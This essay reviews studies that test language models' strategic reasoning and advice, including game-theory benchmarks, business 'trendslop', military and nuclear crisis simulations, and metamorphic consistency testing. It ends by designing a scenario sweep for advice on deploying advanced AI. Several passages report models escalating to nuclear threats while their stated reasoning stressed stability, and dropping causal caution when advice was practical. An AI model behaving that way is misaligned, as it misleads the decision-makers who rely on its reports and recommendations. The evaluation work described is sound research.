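Exploitability is the total that the players could gain if each switched to the best reply to the other's strategy, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. An answer counted as a success if its exploitability, divided by twice the range of the payoffs, was below 0.10. The model had four attempts at each game, and only the best counted.

The model succeeded in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Solved examples lowered its score on the smallest games from 34% to 10%. A rule that picks the action with the best worst-case payoff for each player succeeded in 72% of the smallest games. Most of these games therefore didn't require calculating a mixed strategy, so harder arithmetic can't fully explain the model's low score. But the random games differ from the famous ones in more than their missing names, so giving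 the model the same matrix with and without its name would be a cleaner test of recall.

Nie and colleagues then trained the model on solved games with two or three actions. Its success rate on five-action games rose from 2% to 61%, or 33% when only the first attempt counted. Rewarding the model for low exploitability, without showing it the solutions, raised the success rate to 37% on average, but individual training runs ranged from 14% to 58%. Reordering the rows and columns hardly affected the trained models' scores. The models had evidently learned a method that also worked on larger games.

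The method stopped working at about 12 actions. The model trained on solved games still succeeded 95% of the time when the researchers hid a three-action game in a 12-action matrix by adding plainly inferior actions, so the length of the matrix was not the obstacle. Part of the problem was the required output, a list of probabilities in a strict format. Training on games with three to five actions improved the strategies for seven-action games, but at 12 actions the model produced no readable answers. Training it to write out its working restored the format in 93% of cases, but it succeeded in only 4% of games. The larger Qwen3-32B gave readable answers only 8% of the time, so its success rate of about 1% is weak evidence about its reasoning.

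### Missing answers recorded as moves

Unreadable answers do more harm when a program replaces them with moves. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked the first release of their study against the transcripts of 1,855 games. A limit of 1,024 tokens, or word pieces, had caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed actions. This invalidated the results for one model, Kimi K2, and affected all four types of game. In a game where two players try to say the same word, 35.7% of the recorded moves were not real answers.

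Suppose silence is the correct move in the altered dilemma, but a model confesses whenever it answers. If 40 of its 100 responses are empty and the program records them as silence, the model will appear to get 40% right, although it never chose correctly. Testers should therefore report the share of valid answers separately and never fill in a move for an empty response.

The audit also found a mistake in the answer key. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated that players with low numbers should bluff 34% of the time, but their calculation used different payoffs from the game the models played. In the exact solution of the real game, these players should bluff two thirds of the time. Correcting another error reversed their result on framing. Describing the game differently left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate near 59%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to about 65%.

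### Defining a concept and using it

A model that explains dominant actions correctly may still fail to find one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from game theory, literature and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even when they defined a concept correctly, they misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, where guessing would get half wrong, and failed about 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example.

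Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that exams work for people because those who can define a concept can generally use it, which need not be true of a model. They support this with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give people the same tasks. A student might well define strict dominance correctly and still fail to construct a game that has it. The models they tested are also old. Even so, a correct definition of dominance in a model's reply is poor evidence that the model has compared the payoffs.

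Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read estimates of hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, from the internal activity of open models. These estimates were usually more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. Acting optimally on the classifiers' estimates would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Like the models that rejected a physics formula and then used it, these models had useful information that did not determine their answers.

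### Whether adaptive play rules out memory

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue that models do reason about strategy. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models played one another and classic programs such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. Successful players became more numerous in the next phase. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, depending on the tournament.

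They argue that memory would help little against new opponents, a random player and an uncertain ending. They also note that the models had distinct styles and discussed their opponents and the time remaining in nearly 32,000 written explanations.

The best evidence is how Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the chance of the match ending. It cooperated 85.2% of the time when that chance was 10%, 76.8% when it was 25% and 2.2% when it was 75%. This is roughly what theory recommends. Suppose the opponent cooperates until you defect and then defects forever, and the match continues each round with probability $\delta$. Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting if

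$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, if } \delta \ge \tfrac12.$$

So cooperation can last when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%.

However, the same lesson appears in the literature on repeated games, often with these same payoffs. Changing the chance of ending rules out a stored answer but not a stored method, just as changing the total price of the bat and ball does. Payne and Alloui-Cros never changed the payoffs. If they had added a 3-point penalty for each defection in the 75% tournament, a model reciting "defect when the end is near" would have kept defecting, while one that used the stated payoffs would have cooperated.

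Play against the new opponents doesn't distinguish reasoning from recitation either, because tit-for-tat adapts to any opponent without reasoning about it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models noticed within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy, but tit-for-tat responds after one. In the 75% tournament, matches averaged only about 1.3 rounds, so there was almost no behavior to adapt to.

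Zheng and colleagues' experiments show how a fixed habit can look like adaptation. After losing at rock-paper-scissors, their models tended to switch to the action that their previous choice would have beaten. For example, a model that lost with rock against paper would play scissors next. This works against a program that repeats its action after a win, and the models beat such a program by an average of 4.5 wins over 50 rounds. But they lost by an average of 6.4 to a program that would switch from paper to rock after that win, while people beat both programs.

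Each model's distinct style could also be a habit. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cooperated 87.6%, 87.1% and 95.7% of the time as the matches became shorter, even though the payoffs favour less cooperation in shorter matches. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending and then chose to cooperate to build trust. Each tournament ran only once, so it is unknown how much the results vary by chance.

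Wording alone can change how often models cooperate. Zheng and colleagues told some players that the dilemma would last one round and others that the chance of another round was zero. Both describe the same game, and people cooperated about 10% of the time under one wording and 9% under the other. The models cooperated 16% of the time with the first wording and 33% with the second, although o1 and DeepSeek-R1 almost always defected under both.

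Stronger evidence of reasoning comes from games that no model has seen. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program to generate two-player betting games and solved 27 of them exactly. Five leading models broke even against perfect play, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, chose an optimal move in 99.1% of its decisions.

Breaking even is a lenient standard, because someone who always plays rock also breaks even against an opponent who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. The models rarely varied their choices as an equilibrium requires, but Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could have gained only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this in the best model.

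A model cannot have memorized the solution to a new game, but it can still use betting methods it knows from other games. Shadarevian and colleagues meant to measure how well such general knowledge carries over. A tester could instead check whether a model notices when a method no longer fits by altering a familiar game, for example by letting the weaker hand win at poker.

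## How model advice responds when the circumstances change

A tester can change the circumstances of a company choosing a strategy or a president facing a naval standoff, and see whether a model's advice changes. In a game, the payoffs determine how a player's choice should change when the rules do. These situations have no payoff matrix, so the tester must judge whether the advice should have changed.

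Advice can be unresponsive, staying the same when a relevant fact changes, or unstable, changing when the user only rewords the question, reorders the options or asks again. Sensitivity tests are designed to detect the first fault and invariance tests the second. A model can have both faults, for instance if it recommends a treaty even when the relevant facts change, but proposes different terms each time it is asked the same question.

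### The same strategy for every company

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina looked for the first fault in business advice, in research that *Harvard Business Review* published in March 2026. They asked seven models to choose between two strategies in each of seven common dilemmas:

- explore new possibilities or exploit existing strengths
- centralize or decentralize
- aim for the short term or the long term
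- compete or collaborate
- change radically or step by step
- offer something distinctive or sell a standard product cheaply
- automate jobs or use AI to help the people who do them ("augmentation")

The researchers varied the wording of the question and the description of the company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate. They ran 15,000 simulations with models including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*.

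The models usually made the same choice. *AI Strategy Consulting*, the University of Duisburg-Essen's summary of the study, reports that almost all of them preferred distinctive products to low prices, and that they nearly always preferred augmentation to automation. They favoured long-term strategies even when the company's survival might depend on short-term measures. Detailed descriptions of the company weakened these preferences only modestly. When the models could avoid choosing, they often recommended both options, which can leave a company without clear priorities.

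The researchers named this tendency "trendslop". In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate who repeats what is popular. The researchers attribute the tendency to the training data, where words such as "augmentation" have pleasant associations and "commodification", their term for competing on cost with a standard product, has unpleasant ones. A surface edit could test this explanation. If a model rejects "commodification" but accepts "being the cheapest reliable supplier", it is responding to the label.

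### When a default is a mistake

A model that uses the details of each situation should vary its choices only if the best choice also varies. The researchers expected varied choices, but the study had no answer key to show that the best choice differed between situations. If augmentation suited 90% of the companies, a perfect adviser would recommend it 90% of the time and might look biased. The agreement among the seven models doesn't show whether they were biased, because they could have learned the same fashion or the same sound evidence.

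A forced choice can also hide how a model responds to the facts. Suppose a model is 95% confident that a perfume maker should offer something distinctive, and 60% confident that a cement maker should. It would give both companies the same advice, even though it is much less confident about the cement maker. Asking how strongly it recommends each option would reveal the difference.

A default recommendation is hardest to defend when a stated fact clearly favours the other option. For example, a company that will run out of cash in three weeks needs to raise money before it makes a ten-year plan. A model that still recommends the long-term strategy is reciting, even if that advice is good for most companies. The overall share of long-term recommendations doesn't show how often models make this mistake.

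*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a small follow-up pilot in which advice was much more responsive to context. Across 240 runs, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both reacted strongly, and details about a specific organization could completely reverse GPT-4o's recommendation. The pilot covered two models, four dilemmas and three versions of the prompt, so each combination had only about ten runs. A reversal also doesn't prove that the model reasoned about the company, since it may have one stock answer for start-ups and another for utilities.

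The University of Duisburg-Essen summary recommends asking a model for the strongest arguments for the less fashionable option. This may not always work, because in the pilot Claude failed to follow 75% of instructions to argue against its usual preference, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o.

### Experts in place of an answer key

When a question has no answer key, a tester can check whether the facts that change a model's advice also change experts' advice. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Human vs. Machine*, using a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan. They recruited 214 people with national-security backgrounds, who played in 48 teams, and had three GPT models simulate similar teams.

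The game has two moves. In the first, a US naval group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats, and the team sets the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well the crew had trained with it. In the second, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China seeks either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. The table shows which of these variations had a statistically significant effect on the teams' choices.

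| Changed fact | Experts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weapon | No | No | No | No |
| Training of the crew | No | Yes | No | No |
| China's response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither the three models nor the experts showed a detectable response when the weapon was less accurate. A tester who assumed that lower accuracy calls for stricter rules might have marked all three models as unresponsive. The experts may have had good reasons not to respond, or they may have shared the models' fault. With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

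A model could react to the facts much as the experts did and still make different choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only ten and nine, respectively.

Lamparth and colleagues tested another change, whose effect should have been much easier to predict. They described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some runs and as an aggressive sociopath in others. None of the models changed its choices significantly. The models were predicting what the team would do rather than advising it, but the descriptions should still have made a large difference.

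The same models were also unstable. They made more aggressive choices when they first had to write out a discussion between the players, although nothing in the crisis had changed. A real discussion could justify a change of mind by raising new considerations, but the simulated players mostly made short statements and rarely disagreed.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students in crisis simulations, giving both the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, after the situation had changed, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched at a similar rate.

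The low agreement with the students doesn't show that the models gave bad advice, because the students' choices weren't necessarily correct. It is more telling that all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round. Their explanations overall stressed stability, cooperation and reducing risk, so a reader who judged the advice by its tone could have missed the escalation.

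### Advice that depends on how the user asks

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, adapted the Taiwan wargame to study the second fault. Five models wrote their advice to the president freely instead of choosing from a list. For each test, the researchers collected 20 answers and used a program to score how similar each of the 190 pairs was in meaning. If $B(a_i,a_j)$ is the similarity of two answers, the inconsistency is the average

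$$\mathbb{E}_{i<j}\big[1-B(a_i,a_j)\big],$$

which is 0 when all the answers are identical. To calibrate the scale, the researchers edited answers to general-knowledge questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning.

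When the researchers repeated the same prompt at the default temperature, all five models gave answers that differed far more than synonyms or rearrangement would explain. The researchers then wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and set the temperature to zero, so that almost all the variation came from the wording. The answers still varied, but much less than in the first test. For three of the four models in this second test, rewording had about the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.2, and for GPT-4 it had less.

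At the default temperature, asking the same question again would have changed the advice more than rephrasing it. Shrivastava and colleagues give a stronger impression of the effect of rewording in their abstract, where they write that it can produce more inconsistency than random sampling. But some of the edits behind this comparison changed the crisis, the country and the adviser's role. They assumed that all these versions called for the same decision, though they acknowledged that differences between the settings might matter.

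The score can also exaggerate disagreement. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 even though both recommended talks through the United Nations and stronger defences for the naval force. One also advised withdrawing a destroyer for repairs, and the other advised letting crews use non-lethal means such as flares. These measures are compatible, and a longer answer might have included both. For a decision-maker, it matters more whether two answers conflict than whether they list the same measures.

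A short instruction can change advice much more than a paraphrase does. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small open model, Mistral-7B, play eight countries over 14 simulated days. They scored its actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. An instruction to think about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the average score from 6.37 to 2.76.

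Elbaum and Panter present this as an easy way to control a model, and a user who prefers restraint is entitled to ask for it. But lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 also cut the score, to 3.33, even though temperature has nothing to do with the crisis or the user's aims. A likely reason is that more random sampling occasionally produces a drastic action, which greatly raises the average on such a lopsided scale. Each result comes from only ten simulations.

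The purpose of a question can also affect the answer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presented the same statistical relationships to four models in academic questions and in requests for practical advice. The models showed "causal caution", which broadly means not treating a correlation as proof of a cause, in 92% to 100% of academic answers but only 7% to 18% of practical ones. Prompting them to correct themselves restored some of the caution, so they had not simply lacked the knowledge. Someone who must act may reasonably rely on a correlation, but she needs the warning more than a student does, because she will face the consequences if the correlation misleads her.

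Even the order of the options can affect a model's advice. Columbia Business School describes an experiment in which AI tools chose the first of two options 63% of the time, although an unbiased model would have chosen each half the time. Pooling the answers to randomly varied prompts brought the share close to 50%, but that doesn't help a user who asks only once.

Using a larger model or letting it reason for longer does not reliably reduce this kind of sensitivity. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested Qwen and Gemma models of several sizes on consumer choices, with cues that suggested buying for pleasure or for practical use. Neither size nor reasoning consistently reduced the effect of the cues on how often the models chose the premium product. Some of that effect may be sensible, though, since a buyer's purpose can be a good reason to choose a different product.

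### Deadlines in a nuclear crisis

It can be hard to tell whether a change in a scenario is relevant to the decision. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both leaders chose from a list of actions that ran from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, but the models saw only the descriptions. Nuclear signalling starts at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850, while full strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

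Nine games had no stated deadline and 12 did. The median of GPT-5.2's highest level in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one. Claude's median was about 850 in both conditions. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose full nuclear war, but twice a random accident built into the simulation changed its choice to full nuclear war.

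There are good reasons to change strategy as a deadline approaches. In an open-ended crisis, a leader who is losing ground can wait for a better opportunity. If whoever is behind on the last turn loses, waiting on that turn achieves nothing. The same logic makes defection more attractive near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But this reasoning treats losing the game as the worst possible outcome. A real country can survive giving up disputed territory but may not survive starting a nuclear war. A deadline can therefore justify taking more risk, but not this much.

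It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the change. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they were part of. GPT-5.2's open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power, while its deadline games included a fight for a regime's survival and fear of a first strike. The higher stakes may have justified some of the escalation. Payne thinks the timing is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would test this directly.

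The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. Never conceding across seven different crises looks more like a fixed habit than a response to circumstances, though not conceding may have been right in some of these positions.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested for both faults on a much larger scale. Two international-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 are about how far to escalate a crisis, and there are 25 each on joining an arms-control agreement, building nuclear weapons and responding to another state's nuclear programme. The scenarios don't name the deciding state, so the researchers could insert different countries. They could also add sentences that increased the pressure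 on the decision-maker.

This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each prompt five times, with the options reshuffled each time. The benchmark has no answer key, so it can measure what changes the models' choices but not whether those choices are good.

The repeated runs give a noise floor. On the escalation prompts, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This sounds worse than it is, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would produce five matching answers in only

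$$0.85^5 \approx 44\%$$

of cases. But such a model would give at least four matching answers in about 84% of cases, and the actual figure was 67%. The disagreement was therefore concentrated in some of the prompts. It was often serious, too: in 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

Changing the country had a large effect. On average across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was deciding, compared with about 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries differ in their nuclear policies and some threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

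The models could still have relied partly on a country's reputation. To check, a tester could describe North Korea's forces and policies without naming it, and then keep the name but change the description. A model that uses the facts should base its advice on the description in both cases.

One added sentence stated that the situation threatened the state's survival, and the next raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. When the suggested response was a strategic strike, the share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A threat to survival is relevant to the decision, but mentioning an option already on the list should carry little weight. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the test can't show whether the threat or the suggestion caused the three increases.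 The five models that didn't change may have disregarded the suggestion or failed to respond to the threat.

DeepSeek was also the least consistent model on escalation when nothing had changed. The two results may be related, because when a model is almost evenly split between answers, chance can change its answer as easily as an extra sentence can.

At least 99% of each model's answers recommended against building nuclear weapons, and the choice of country made no significant difference. This pattern is the same as in the business study and has the same two possible explanations. Not building nuclear weapons may be the right advice for all these countries, or the models may give that advice whatever the scenario contains.

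None of these experiments covers the transition to advanced AI. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, but in a conventional naval crisis. The closest parallel to a joint slowdown is the benchmark's arms-control question, about whether a state should cooperate with an agreement. GLM and Gemini declined about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers.

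The choice between cooperating and declining left out what many of the models would have recommended. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to three arms-control prompts, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A government considering a slowdown would need to know those conditions. If cheating became harder to detect, a model might still recommend cooperation but with stricter inspections, and a test that recorded only "cooperate" would miss the change.

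## Designing a scenario sweep for advice about advanced AI

The naval wargame compared models with people who knew such crises professionally. Nobody has comparable experience of the transition to advanced AI, but a tester can still change one fact in a scenario and check whether the advice changes as it should. Models suit this kind of test because they can start each time from a blank conversation, whereas a human expert asked the same question ten times will remember her earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them. In the comments on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, a post in favour of building AI systems for strategic analysis, one reader asks for a way to validate AI strategy advice. Another comment lists as an advantage that people can rerun such systems on different inputs and see how the analysis changes.

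A *parameter sweep* is a systematic way to do this. The tester asks the same question many times, varying one stated quantity across a range. The hard part is working out beforehand how the answers should relate to one another.

### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers have the same difficulty with programs whose output nobody can easily check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Confirming that no shorter route exists is hard in a large network, but the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The two distances should be equal. If they differ, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't say which.

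The original problem is the *source input* and the edited one is the *follow-up input*. A *metamorphic relation* states how the outputs for the two must relate, and a *violation* is a pair of outputs that breaks it. If $f$ is the program, the relation has the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big),$$

where $R_i$ describes how the inputs relate (same network, ends swapped) and $R_o$ how the outputs must relate (same distance).

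Most relations hold only under certain conditions. Chen and colleagues point out that swapping the ends proves nothing in a network where some links run only one way. Satisfying a relation also doesn't prove that a program works. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a relation as a necessary condition for correctness, and a program that gave every distance as zero would still satisfy the swapping relation.

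Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest trial of the method on language models in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18% of the tests violated the relation being tested, but the rate for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The 80% rate came from swapping two people or things in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, which should reverse the answer. When the relationship was the same in both directions, so the swap should have changed nothing, the rate was 6%.

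### False alarms

Cho and colleagues then read more than 900 of the violations and judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software they used, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause was an edit that changed too much or too little. One edit was supposed to add a harmless misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which few people could read. In other cases, the software compared the answers incorrectly. For example, it counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

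Repeating the test doesn't remove these errors. When Cho and colleagues ran the failed tests ten times, 46% of violations due to a faulty edit recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those due to real faults. A bad edit is present in every run, while a model may make its own mistake only in some. The tester therefore has to catch bad edits before running anything.

Whether an edit suits a test can depend on the output the tester asks for. Zheng and colleagues suggest that changing "the movie is good" to "the movie is excellent" should not alter a model's verdict that a review is positive. This holds if the model must choose between positive, neutral and negative. But if the model gives a score, "excellent" should score higher. Cho and colleagues mention a similar pair, "great" and "superb", as a source of trouble. Similarly, an edit to a request for advice may properly change how strongly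 the model recommends an option, even if it should not change which option the model recommends.

Software can filter out some bad edits. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, kept an edited sentence only if another model classified it and the original as implying each other. Human annotators mostly agreed that the accepted edits preserved the correct label. But one of the paper's example edits turns a "fresh perspective" into a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", with a score of 0.65 out of 1 for having the same meaning. A person should read every edit, which is feasible for a sweep of a few dozen prompts. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, advises people who test their own systems to start with only five to ten relations.

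### An invented scenario

Designing a sweep takes five steps:

1. Fix the decision and the objective.
2. List the parameters that bear on the decision and choose a range for each.
3. State each relation together with the conditions under which it holds.
4. Have people who disagree about policy review the relations.
5. Write the prompts.

The objective comes first because how a fact bears on a decision depends on what the decision is for. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, also puts the rationale and objectives before the comparison of options.

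The following scenario and its numbers are invented. A developer could deploy a powerful AI system today, and its only rival could deploy a similar one in $L$ months. Deploying today carries a 20% risk of a catastrophic accident, and every 6 months of delay for further safety work halves that risk. If the developer delays beyond $L$ months, the rival deploys first, with an accident risk of $q$. Only the first deployment carries any risk, and the two companies can't agree to wait or share their safety work. The developer's only aim is to minimize the risk of an accident.

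Each of the last few conditions rules out a sensible answer that would spoil the test. For example, if the companies could make an agreement, a good adviser might recommend a joint delay, which could be safer than either company deploying alone.

The parameters are the lead, the rival's risk, the starting risk and the time it takes to halve it. As long as the developer deploys first, every extra month of delay lowers the risk, so it should use its whole lead. The risk is then

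$$r(L) = 0.2 \times 2^{-L/6},$$

which is 10% for a lead of 6 months and 5% for a lead of 12. Suppose the rival's risk is 7%. With a 6-month lead, the developer should let the rival go first, because 7% is less than 10%. With a 12-month lead, it should use the whole lead and deploy at 5%.

The *switch point* $L^*$ is the lead at which the two options are equally risky:

$$0.2 \times 2^{-L^*/6} = q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L^* = 6\,\log_2\frac{0.2}{q}.$$

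For $q = 7\%$ this gives about 9.1 months. Economists who appraise public spending use the same idea, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has a chapter on "switching values".

Varying both the lead and the rival's risk gives a small answer key:

| Lead | Risk after using the whole lead | Rival's risk 3.5% | Rival's risk 7% | Rival's risk 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
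| 2 months | 15.9% | Rival first | Rival first | Rival first |
| 6 months | 10.0% | Rival first | Rival first | Use the lead |
| 12 months | 5.0% | Rival first | Use the lead | Use the lead |
| 18 months | 2.5% | Use the lead | Use the lead | Use the lead |

Each option is right in six of the twelve cases, so a model that always gives the same advice will get half of them wrong. The study of business strategy had no answer key, so the models' uniform answers were hard to interpret.

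### Five relations

A relation consists of a condition for using it, a change to the question and a rule that the answers must obey. Testers should settle the condition before they see any answers, as they should with the predictions for any variant test. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) did this for 50 relations, which test small models that give probabilities for fixed answers such as "yes" and "no". Five kinds of relation are enough for the scenario.

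An *unchanged* relation requires the same advice when nothing relevant has changed. The tester can rename the companies, write "a year" for "12 months" or list the options in reverse. Harder versions change the numbers without changing the best choice. In the formula, the switch point depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so halving the starting risk to 10% and the rival's risk to 3.5% leaves the best choice the same for every lead. Doubling both the lead and the halving time doesn't change the choice either. A model that reacts to the size of the numbers will fail these versions.

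Adding an irrelevant option shouldn't affect the choice between the existing ones, but Feng restricts this law to options that don't overlap with them. The law covers adding "Redesign the company's logo" but not "Wait until outside auditors approve the system", because the auditors might finish before or after the lead runs out.

A *monotone* relation requires that changing a parameter in one direction never shifts the advice in the wrong direction. A longer lead or a riskier rival never weakens the case for using the lead, and a higher starting risk never strengthens it. If the model only chooses between two options, most shifts in its advice won't be visible, so the prompt should also ask it to rate how strongly it favours its choice, from 0 to 100.

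Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied relations of this kind to questions nobody could yet answer. They asked models to forecast quantities for a series of years, such as the men's 100 metres world record, which can get faster but never slower. GPT-4's forecasts strongly violated the required order on 16% of these questions.

A *switching* relation requires the recommendation to change once, and in the right place. If the rival's risk is 7% and the lead grows from 2 months to 18, the advice should change from "rival first" to "use the lead" at about 9 months. Doubling the rival's risk to 14% should move the change 6 months earlier, to 3.1 months, and halving it to 3.5% should move it 6 months later, to 15.1. The tester should not score answers very close to the switch point, because either choice is reasonable there. At exactly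 9 months, for example, the two risks are 7.07% and 7%.

The sweep needs the switching relation because a model could satisfy all the others while always giving the same recommendation. Feng's coherence test had no such relation. The 21 models he tested scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100, while a dummy that ignored its input and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4.

A *symmetric* relation covers cases where two actors exchange places. In chess, if White and Black swap positions, each should take on the other's chances. Fluri and colleagues tested this on 400,000 positions with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Its evaluation changed by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.07% of them, or about 280 positions. In each of these, at least one of its two evaluations was wrong, and no human had to know the correct evaluation to find the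 error.

The tester might first describe an American developer with a Chinese rival, and then a Chinese developer with an American one. The leader should get the same advice both times, provided the numbers already include everything relevant about the two companies. The tester should state this in the prompt. Otherwise a model could reasonably use other information about each country, as models may have done when the nuclear benchmark changed the name of the state.

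In a stricter version, the rival asks the question. If both companies want only the lowest accident risk, they should agree on who goes first. With a rival risk of 7%, the rival should go first when the lead is 6 months and the leader should go first when it is 12 months, whichever company asks.

Finally, *coherent* relations require a model's probabilities to fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten such rules. One of them links a forecast $F$ of an event $P$ to forecasts that assume another event $Q$ does or doesn't happen:

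$$F(P) = F(P \mid Q)\,F(Q) + F(P \mid \neg Q)\,\big(1 - F(Q)\big).$$

Suppose the developer has a 12-month lead and plans to use all of it, but there is a 30% chance that the rival will deploy early. The overall accident risk is then

$$0.3 \times 7\% + 0.7 \times 5\% = 5.6\%.$$

If a model accepts all three inputs but puts the overall risk at 8%, its answers are inconsistent, because an average of 5% and 7% can't be 8%.

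Two questions can look like opposites even though their probabilities need not add up to 100%. For example, either the developer or the rival could deploy first, but there may be no deployment at all. Paleka and colleagues had a language model check each set of questions and reject any without the intended logical structure. The questions should also specify which plan the developer follows. Otherwise, a forecast of an accident depends on what the developer does, which may depend on the advice. Fluri and colleagues warn that their checks aren't designed for predictions that influence their own outcome.

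The tester must also decide how large an inconsistency to tolerate. Feng allows 5 percentage points for every relation, which would be far too lenient here, since the whole decision turns on a difference of 2 or 3 points. Paleka and colleagues use a measure that is stricter near 0% and 100%. They imagine a trader who bets against the model's forecasts and calculate the profit the trader could guarantee. For an event $x$ and its opposite, the profit is

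$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\right).$$

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for a failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also 10 points away from totaling 100%, but they give 0.057. This measure suits accident risks, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters much more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

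### When the objective is missing

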